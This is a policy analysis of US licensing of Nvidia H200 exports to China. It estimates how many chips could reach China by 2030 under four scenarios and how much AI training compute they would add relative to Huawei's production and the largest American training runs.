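A final defence bill that clearly covers the H200 would be the strongest sign that the policy is ending. If the bill leaves the H200 out, the policy will probably last through 2027, because Trump supports it and Democrats lack the votes to override him.

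Trump cannot run again in 2028, and his successor could reverse the policy within days of taking office. The successor's party may be a weak predictor of whether that happens. The Biden administration kept the H100 out of China but let Nvidia sell the H20, and Republicans have been among the strongest critics of Trump's H200 decision.

By January 2029 the H200 will also be an old chip. If BIS has kept the same ceilings, ending the sales will cost Nvidia little, and continuing them will do less to help Chinese developers catch up with American ones. The next president's more important choice may be whether to let China buy Blackwell.

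## How many licensed chips could reach China by 2030

By November 2026, perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 licensed H200s had reached mainland China. How many arrive by the end of 2030 depends on the smallest of five limits: what Nvidia can supply, what the 50 percent cap allows, what US licences cover, what Beijing lets in, and what Chinese companies can pay for and power. In late 2026, Beijing's limit was by far the smallest.

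| Limit | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026 | More than 2 million |
| The 50 percent cap | About 790,000 to 1 million |
| US licences for Nvidia chips by May 2026 | Almost 580,000 |
| Nvidia's remaining H200 stock | About 500,000 to 600,000 |
| Approvals Beijing was considering in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |

### Where the figure of 900,000 comes from

Many accounts of the January 2026 rule say its cap would let China buy about 900,000 H200s. The calculation appears to come from *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), which Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published three days after BIS issued the rule.

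They started with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. The H200 came out well after the H100, so they judged that about 2 million of these were H200s. They then added AMD's MI325X sales, equivalent to another 97,000 H200s in speed on 8-bit calculations.

They then needed the American share. Epoch AI had estimated that in early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power and other countries, not counting China, had 11.5 percent. That gives the United States about 87 percent of the total outside China, which Egan and Sanders put at roughly 85 percent. The cap is half of American sales:

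(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000

The result is in H200-equivalents, a count that converts other chips into H200s by computing speed. H200s alone come to 850,000.

Two of these inputs are rough, because Nvidia does not publish H200 sales separately and the American share covers all AI chips, not just H200s. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), also uses Epoch AI's data but assumes that 75 percent of H200s went to the United States. It estimates about 787,500 H200s and 29,600 MI325Xs, with a likely maximum of 1 million chips. The CNAS share seems more suitable because China should be excluded from the total, as Nvidia could not legally sell the H200 there in those years.

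The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) repeats the CNAS figure of 2 million H200s but describes them as sales to the United States rather than worldwide. Half of 2 million would be 1 million, which is one source of the higher figures in circulation.

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) puts the cap at 900,000 chips, not counting future American sales. Future sales are unlikely to raise the cap much. IFP reports that Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s for American data centres, they would have raised the cap by only 11,500.

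The cap could be much higher if Nvidia and AMD sold every older chip that now qualifies, including the H100. CNAS puts that total at 2.3 million H200-equivalents. But there is no sign that Nvidia has a large stock of H100s or plans to make more.

### Whether Nvidia still makes the H200

In November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told CNBC that the company no longer shipped the H200 anywhere, according to a Russian translation by Minval, an Azerbaijani news site. This goes further than her statement to investors, which covered only licensed Hopper sales to China. Nvidia does not appear to have announced that it has stopped making the H200, but it would have little reason to make more if it isn't shipping any.

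Nvidia did make H200s for China earlier in the year. Newsmax's *Nvidia Sounds Out TSMC for 2M China H200 Chip Orders* (2025), a Reuters report, put Nvidia's stock at 700,000 in December 2025, including about 100,000 GH200s, which combine a Hopper GPU with a general-purpose Nvidia processor. According to IFP, Nvidia had made another 250,000 H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly halted production and moved the capacity to Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing's approval. Later that month, Jensen Huang said production was restarting.

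If Nvidia had sold none of these chips, it would have had about 950,000 by March. By August it held only around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Based on Nvidia's licensed revenue, sales to China account for at most about 120,000 of the difference. Nvidia may have sold the rest elsewhere, or the 950,000 estimate may be too high.

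The chips Nvidia held in August could be the ones Reuters' sources said were in Hong Kong in November. If so, Nvidia still owned most of them and could send them to another country. Its customers were still fully using their H200s, and IFP notes that the typical rental price for one rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later.

### What a production restart would take

Once that stock is gone, Nvidia would have to restart production, which could take most of a year. Huang said in 2025 that restarting the supply chain for the similar H20 would take nine months (Ferreira, 2025, *TSMC Secures 300,000 H20 AI Chip Order*).

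Making new H200s would also use memory that could go into better chips. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. The B200 is so much faster that American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This is the worst case because it assumes memory makers cannot increase production.

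Nvidia told Reuters that licensed H200 sales would not affect its ability to supply American customers. This is more plausible for chips it has already made than for new ones. In August 2026, customers' forecasts implied that demand would double in the following year, but Nvidia thought it could increase supply by only about 70 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). Nvidia could hardly give the factory-capacity certification that the January rule requires for new H200s while turning away Rubin orders.

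The shortage may ease by 2028, but by then the factories may have switched to newer products. IFP notes that TSMC is converting some of the production lines that can make the H200 to a newer process, and that memory makers are devoting much of their new capacity to the next generation of memory. Packaging is less of a problem, because the American company Amkor reportedly handles most of it for China's H200s.

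### Licences and Beijing's approval

The US government had approved almost 580,000 Nvidia chips for China by May 2026 and has licensed more buyers since. In March officials were considering a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco*. AMD's MI325X would count towards the same limit. At 75,000 each, the roughly two dozen companies with licences by November could buy 1.8 million chips, about twice what the overall cap allows. But some of these companies are only distributors or server assemblers, so the real total is probably lower.

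The approvals also make it unclear how strictly officials apply the cap. By May they had approved about 300,000 chips from companies other than Nvidia, presumably mostly AMD. That is ten times the number of MI325Xs that IFP thinks the cap would allow. If the chips were MI325Xs, the cap does little to limit exports. But many may have been AMD's weaker MI308, which AMD had applied to sell in 2025, before the cap existed.

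Beijing's limit is tighter but less certain. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately, so the 200,000 chips it was reportedly considering in July were not a fixed quota. Companies received their 30,000 to 50,000 chips over roughly four months. At that pace, about 100,000 to 150,000 would arrive each year.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead attributed the low numbers to a "paucity of orders" from China on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the orders for more than 2 million H200s that Reuters reported in December 2025, unless he meant orders that Beijing had allowed to go ahead. He also said he did not expect US policy on the H200 to change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent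 Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

### Money and electricity

Chinese companies could afford far more H200s than they have received. At Nvidia's reported price of $27,000, the orders for 2 million would have cost $54 billion. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed H200 imports, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. That would buy about 530,000 H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered RTX Pro 5500 cards with a total list price of more than $35 billion, according to CNA, enough for 1.3 million H200s.

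Electricity is a serious limit in Hong Kong, where Beijing reportedly wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips. It matters much less on the mainland. A million H200s and their servers would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Running all year, they would use about 11 terawatt-hours, or roughly 0.1 percent of China's electricity. A company might still wait months for a suitable building and grid connection.

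### How long the chips last

Some chips will break or become too expensive to run before 2030. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CFO talks $5B AI GPU revenue in China* (2025) quotes Kress as saying that a buyer would be paying for a cluster's power for "four, six years or even further". IFP cites Nvidia executives, who said in February 2026 that much of the company's six-year-old Ampere hardware was sold out in the cloud, and Google, which said its eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use.

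Both companies benefit if their chips seem durable, and a shortage keeps old hardware in use longer than usual. But Chinese companies face a worse shortage than American ones, so they have even more reason to keep old chips. The first licensed H200s reached the mainland around August 2026 and will be less than four and a half years old at the end of 2030.

The estimates below assume that companies lose 5 percent of their remaining chips each year to breakdowns and early retirement. This is a guess, because neither Nvidia nor its Chinese customers publish such figures. If companies instead scrapped every chip after exactly four years, they would lose only those delivered in 2026.

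Age matters more for the 1.1 to 1.6 million H20s that China bought before April 2025, because most will be about six years old by the end of 2030. If 5 percent stop working each year, roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million would still be running then, but most would be out of use if chips last only six years.

### Four scenarios for the end of 2030

The ranges in this table are this report's own estimates, not forecasts from the sources above. They cover licensed chips that reach the mainland, including those delivered in 2026, but not smuggled chips or RTX cards.

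| Scenario | Delivered by the end of 2030 | Still running then |
|---|---|---|
| Sales stay ended | 30,000–120,000 | 25,000–100,000 |
| Beijing admits the Hong Kong stock | 200,000–650,000 | 170,000–540,000 |
| Licensed H200 sales resume | 430,000–1 million | 390,000–900,000 |
| The US allows a Blackwell-class chip | 80,000–1.3 million | 75,000–1.2 million |

In the scenario where sales do not resume, the low figure counts only the chips that large internet companies had reportedly received by November 2026. The high figure assumes that China eventually receives every H200 that Nvidia's licensed revenue could account for.

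In the scenario where Beijing admits the Hong Kong stock, the low figure assumes officials stop at the roughly 200,000 chips they were considering in July. The high figure adds all 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong to the 50,000 already on the mainland. Both assume the chips arrive during 2027. If Nvidia still owns the chips, it would also have to resume sales. If Hong Kong holds only the 40,000 to 90,000 chips that Nvidia's revenue leaves unaccounted for, the result would be no larger than if sales did not resume.

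In the scenario where licensed H200 sales resume in 2027, the low figure assumes that Beijing keeps admitting about 100,000 chips a year until 2030, which Nvidia could supply from stock. The high figure is the upper estimate of the cap. Nvidia has 600,000 chips in stock and has already sold 120,000, so it would need to make about 280,000 more to reach the cap. Those chips would use memory that could otherwise go into 210,000 B200s.

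The Blackwell scenario assumes, from a literal reading of President Trump's remark of November 2026, that permission comes two or three years after it, and that deliveries start eight months after permission, as they did for the H200. In the low case, permission comes in late 2029 and Beijing admits 100,000 chips a year, so only 50,000 Blackwells arrive in time, in addition to the 30,000 H200s from 2026.

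In the high case, permission for Blackwell sales comes in late 2028, and buyers' budgets become the main limit. Bernstein's forecasts imply that Chinese companies will spend about $85 billion on AI chips in 2028. If Nvidia got a third of that and charged about $62,500 per chip, in line with a low estimate of the American price of a B300 server, it could sell about 450,000 chips a year. By the end of 2030, that would add about 680,000 Blackwell chips to the 650,000 H200s in the high case for the Hong Kong stock.

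The 50 percent cap would probably not limit licensed exports to China. IFP cites a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwell orders in late 2025. If three-quarters of those chips went to the United States, the cap would allow exports of at least 1.35 million chips to China.

A cheaper, half-sized chip such as the proposed B30A could sell in larger numbers for the same money. The number of chips sold is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power China would gain from Blackwell sales. A B300 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, while a B30A would do it about 1.14 times as fast.

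## How much training compute the sales would add by 2030

If licensed H200 sales resume in 2027, Chinese companies could have 390,000 to 900,000 of the chips running at the end of 2030. In 100 days, these chips could together perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations, or roughly 400 to 900 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. No single company would own them all, so the largest training run on these chips would probably be about a tenth of that size.

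The best-known published estimates of how much compute H200 sales would add stop at 2026 or 2027, and they assume many more chips than Beijing has let in.

### What the published estimates cover

Khan and colleagues examined how H200 sales would change the American lead in computing power from chips made in 2026. They assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies, and that each dollar would buy 70 percent as much training speed as it would with Blackwell chips. Their nine scenarios varied Chinese demand and the precision at which American companies compute.

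They estimate that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.3 and 4.0 times if American companies compute at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if they make full use of Blackwell's 4-bit speed. Their institute's earlier estimate for the B30A ranged from a fourfold American lead to a slight Chinese one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the same institute's estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year if the United States set no limit.

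McGuire assumed even larger sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each would get 750,000 in 2026. Each company's chips would have nearly three times the computing power he gives for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the largest operating in December 2025.

Estimates from early 2026 were based on the 50 percent cap in the January rule. CNAS estimated that the cap allowed 890,000 H200-equivalents, compared with the 390,000 China might make domestically in 2026. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* concluded that sales at the full cap would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline.

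Two other studies extend to 2030 but do not estimate the effect of H200 sales. Epoch AI compared Huawei's and Nvidia's plans and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that training one leading model by 2030 will take millions of GPUs if current trends continue.

| Source | H200s assumed | Result | Years covered |
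|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | No limit | American lead in new computing power falls from 21–49 times to 1.3–6.7 times | 2026 |
| McGuire | 3 million, then 4.5 million | More in 2026 than China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029 | Sales in 2026 and 2027 |
| CNAS | 890,000, including AMD chips | 2.3 times China's own output | 2026 |
| IAPS | 890,000, including AMD chips | More than 250 percent above the baseline | 2026 |
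| Epoch AI | None | Huawei stays three to four years behind | To 2030 |
| CSIS | None | Millions of GPUs for one run | To 2030 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how many chips each estimate assumes China will buy. McGuire's figure for 2026 is more than three times what CNAS thought the cap allowed, and at least 60 times the number that Beijing had reportedly let in by November. McGuire wrote before BIS published the cap, as did Khan and colleagues. They were estimating what China might buy if Washington allowed it. In December 2025 it was reasonable to expect Beijing to accept a chip that its companies badly wanted.

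The estimates also use very different figures for China's own production. The table compares the full cap of 890,000 H200-equivalents with each figure. The Institute for Progress range comes from IAPS, and McGuire's figure is the 2 million chips in his high case, converted to H200-equivalents by peak speed.

| Estimate of China's output in 2026 | H200-equivalents | Full cap compared with that output |
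|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 227,400–606,400 | 1.5–3.9 times |
| CNAS | 390,000 | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, Huawei only | 880,000 | 1.0 times |
| McGuire, high case, Huawei only | About 1.3 million | 0.7 times |

CNAS averaged two forecasts, one of which assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI published its estimate later, when it was clear that Huawei was using slower memory for half its output. The same H200 shipment therefore looks less than half as important in Epoch AI's figures as in CNAS's.

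An increase of more than 250 percent from 890,000 chips implies a baseline of about 350,000 H200-equivalents, which is roughly a year of domestic production. China already owned far more than that. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and that this was roughly a third of China's total. That puts the total at about 2 million H200-equivalents, so sales at the full cap would have raised it by around 45 percent.

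### What one H200 can contribute

The size of a training run depends on how many chips a company uses, how fast they work and how long it runs them:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds × share given to one run

An H200 has a peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

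If every chip works on the same training run, 10,000 H200s perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 200,000 perform 6.8 × 10²⁶ and 600,000 perform 2.1 × 10²⁷. The smallest run uses about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's training run. The largest uses all the H200s reported in Hong Kong in November 2026.

Utilisation of 40 percent would be hard to reach with hundreds of thousands of chips, but a company that did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits could nearly double the resulting compute.

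### The four delivery scenarios

The next table applies the formula to the chips that might still be running at the end of 2030 in each delivery scenario. A Blackwell B300 counts as 2.3 H200s. The last column assumes that one training run uses a tenth of the computing power.

| Scenario | H200-equivalents running | Operations if all serve one run | Operations if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stay ended | 25,000–100,000 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ – 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ – 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
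| Beijing admits the Hong Kong stock | 170,000–540,000 | 5.8 × 10²⁶ – 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ – 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Licensed H200 sales resume | 390,000–900,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ – 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ – 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| The US allows a Blackwell-class chip | 140,000–2.1 million | 4.8 × 10²⁶ – 7 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ – 7 × 10²⁶ |

A tenth is a guess, but a plausible one. If four large companies split the chips equally and one of them puts 40 percent of its share into a single training run, that run uses a tenth of the total.

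It would need the rest for other work. The Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running its public models. Serving users also takes a lot of computing power, although IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s.

The reported American limit of 75,000 or 100,000 chips per customer may also reduce the share. A company that devoted 100,000 H200s to a single training run could complete 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. For a larger run on licensed chips, it would need a higher limit or another company's H200s. Beijing could press companies to pool their chips, but a single run works best when the chips are on the same site with fast links between them, and moving several companies' servers to one place would be slow and expensive.

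Even the lowest figure in the last column is more than twice the size of V3's training run. A few thousand H200s are enough to train a serious model, so small deliveries can matter a lot to one developer while adding little to the national total.

### Early H200s and late Blackwells

The table shows what the chips could do at the end of 2030, but a chip that arrives in 2027 can also train models for the three years before then. This matters a lot when comparing H200s with Blackwells.

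If 600,000 H200s enter the mainland around the middle of 2027 and companies lose 5 percent of them each year, the chips would provide about 1.9 million chip-years by the end of 2030. If every chip were training all the time at 40 percent utilisation, that would be 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations.

In the high Blackwell case, about 680,000 B300s arrive between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. Their combined speed is about three times that of the surviving H200s, but by the end of 2030 they have been running for only nine months on average. By then they have contributed 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, less than two-thirds of the H200s' total. They would soon overtake the H200s' total after 2030.

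A company would do better with H200s in 2027 if it wants to run many experiments and train several models before 2030, but the Blackwells would be preferable for one very large run in 2030.

### From gross to net

These are gross figures. The net addition allows for displaced domestic chips and for older chips that the imports release from inference:

net addition = imported chips used for training − training capacity of displaced domestic chips + training chips released from inference

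Take 400,000 H200s, near the bottom of the range if licensed sales resume. Suppose companies train on 350,000 and use 50,000 to serve users. When memory bandwidth sets the pace, an H200 generates text 1.43 times as fast as an H800, so the 50,000 could release about 72,000 H800s for training. If the imports also displaced Ascends with a combined peak speed equal to 100,000 H200s, the net addition would be:

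350,000 + 72,000 − 100,000 = 322,000 H200-equivalents

That is about a fifth less than the gross figure. The deduction for Ascends might be too large, since they perform worse in practice than their peak speed implies. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, compared with 77 percent based on peak speed. Using the 60 percent figure reduces the deduction to about 78,000.

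The released older chips probably won't last until 2030. Nvidia stopped selling the H800 in China in late 2023, so most H800s there will be about seven years old by then. If none are still in use, the net addition in this example falls to 250,000.

Even now, China may not have many chips to free up for training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's legal purchases of foreign chips are equivalent to more than 460,000 H100s. The H20 accounts for about 224,000 of these and AMD's MI308X for about 22,000. The remaining H100-equivalents, around 215,000, come from chips such as the A100, A800 and H800, some of which are already training models. Smuggled chips would add to this remainder.

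The H20s sold under the August 2025 licences hardly affect the total. Four or five thousand of them could free at most about 6,000 H800s for training, and probably closer to 1,000 when each chip serves many users. The RTX Pro 5500 could have a much larger effect. If Chinese customers receive 300,000 to 600,000 cards and each does a third of an H800's inference work, the cards could free 100,000 to 200,000 H800s, assuming at least that many are serving users. But sales of those cards do not depend on the H200 policy, so their effect should be counted separately.

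It is harder to estimate how far the imports would displace domestic chips. A TrendForce forecast that included H200 sales, reported by I-Connect007, put imported chips at nearly 30 percent of China's high-end market in 2026 and domestic chips at about 50 percent. By August, with H200 deliveries still uncertain, TrendForce (2026) expected domestic chips to take nearly 90 percent.

As with Bernstein's forecasts, this doesn't necessarily mean that domestic companies gained the sales Nvidia lost. If domestic sales stayed the same while the market shrank by 44 percent, they would make up 90 percent of it. The shortage of Ascend chips still suggests little displacement in 2026.

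### Compared with China's own chips

The full Hong Kong stock would have equalled about two-thirds of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. The H200s that reached the mainland equal at most 6 percent of that power.

Forecasts of Chinese production become much less certain after 2027. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes 2 million Ascend 950s in 2027, equal to about 1 million H200s in peak speed. If Huawei repeated that output each year through 2030, it would add almost 5 million H200-equivalents between 2026 and 2030. If its output doubled every year after 2027, the total would be about 16 million. The high figure of 900,000 working H200s would equal 18 percent of the lower total and 6 percent of the higher one.

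Epoch AI's forecast is less far below this range than it first appears. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. But Nvidia's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 23 million H100s and is growing quickly. If it grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, 1 percent of it in 2028 would be equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

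The H200s would matter most in the next two or three years. By 2030 they would probably be a modest part of China's total training compute, unless Huawei's production falls short of expectations.

The imported chips could still matter more for training than their share suggests. Epoch AI points out that China's domestic chips are spread among many developers and tend to have more defects, which makes very large training runs harder. Developers also need more of the domestic chips. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* suggests it might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s.

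Software could change the comparison just as much. If a tenth of a stock of Ascends equivalent to 5 million H200s were used for one training run at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. At the 11.67 percent utilisation that engineers in Shenzhen first achieved on the 910C, they would perform 5 × 10²⁶. The high case for H200s, 3.1 × 10²⁶, is less than a fifth of the first figure but more than half of the second.

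### The largest American runs in 2030

Nobody knows how large American training runs will be in 2030, but the largest existing data centres give a starting point for an estimate. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would have matched the computing power of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, as it stood in March 2026. A training run using the whole site for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation would have performed 9.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

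McGuire reports that the computation behind the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Four more years at that rate would take the American run to 3 × 10²⁹ operations by March 2030. Growth in hardware would give a lower estimate of 4.4 × 10²⁸, based on Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year.

The slower rate, 2.6 times a year, is the safer guide because training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for long. If the two rates lasted four years, the largest run's share of all computing power would rise almost sevenfold. But even the slower rate requires developers to keep finding enormous amounts of money and electricity.

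CSIS's forecast of millions of GPUs leads to a similar result. Three million of Nvidia's Rubin chips, running at 16-bit precision for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, would perform about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. The starting point could be too low, however. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) puts the largest data centre at 470,000 H200-equivalents, a CNAS figure based on announced capacity. Using that figure would raise both projections by about two-thirds.

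The next table compares the high end of each delivery scenario with the smaller American projection, 4.4 × 10²⁸.

| Scenario, high end | All chips in one run | A tenth in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Sales stay ended | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Beijing admits the Hong Kong stock | 4% | 0.4% |
| Licensed H200 sales resume | 7% | 0.7% |
| The US allows a Blackwell-class chip | 16% | 1.6% |

Measured against the larger projection, every percentage would be about one-seventh as large. H200s alone would therefore not let a Chinese company match the largest American training runs of 2030 if American growth continues at close to these rates. A company with a tenth of 900,000 H200s could complete a run about a third as large as Colossus 2 could have managed in March 2026.

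This is also why the warnings about H200 sales in 2026 can be right even though the effect in 2030 is small. CNAS noted that the American lead would widen if Chinese imports stayed fixed while American computing power kept about tripling each year. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia produces the equivalent of 900,000 H200s in about two weeks.

China would also have chips other than H200s. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China made itself. The gap is wider between individual sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. A few hundred thousand H200s in one place would increase the size of China's largest training cluster by a much larger proportion than its total supply.

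### Which assumptions move the answer most

The baseline for the next table is 400,000 H200s in 2030, with a tenth of them used in one 100-day training run at 40 percent utilisation and no displacement. That run would total 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Each row changes only one assumption from this baseline.

| Assumption | Range tested | Operations in the largest run | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
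| H200s running | 25,000–900,000 | 8.5 × 10²⁴ – 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 36 |
| Share given to one run | 2.5–50% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ – 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 20 |
| Length of the run | 60–180 days | 8.2 × 10²⁵ – 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 |
| Utilisation | 25–50% | 8.5 × 10²⁵ – 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| Precision | 16-bit or 8-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁶ – 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| Displaced domestic chips | 45–0% of the imports | 7.5 × 10²⁵ – 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 |

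The amount of training compute added depends most on the number of chips, which in late 2026 depended mainly on Beijing, and next on the share used in a single training run. At the low end, one company owns a tenth of the H200s in China and uses a quarter of them in one run. At the high end, one run uses half of all the H200s in the country, which would require companies to pool chips or American officials to raise the limit per customer.

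The disputed displacement rate affects the result less than either, at least within this range. The 45 percent figure comes from Bernstein's market forecasts and applies only if H200 sales do not expand the market. Displacement of nearly 100 percent would change the result completely, but for that to happen Huawei would need enough spare Ascends to replace almost every imported H200.
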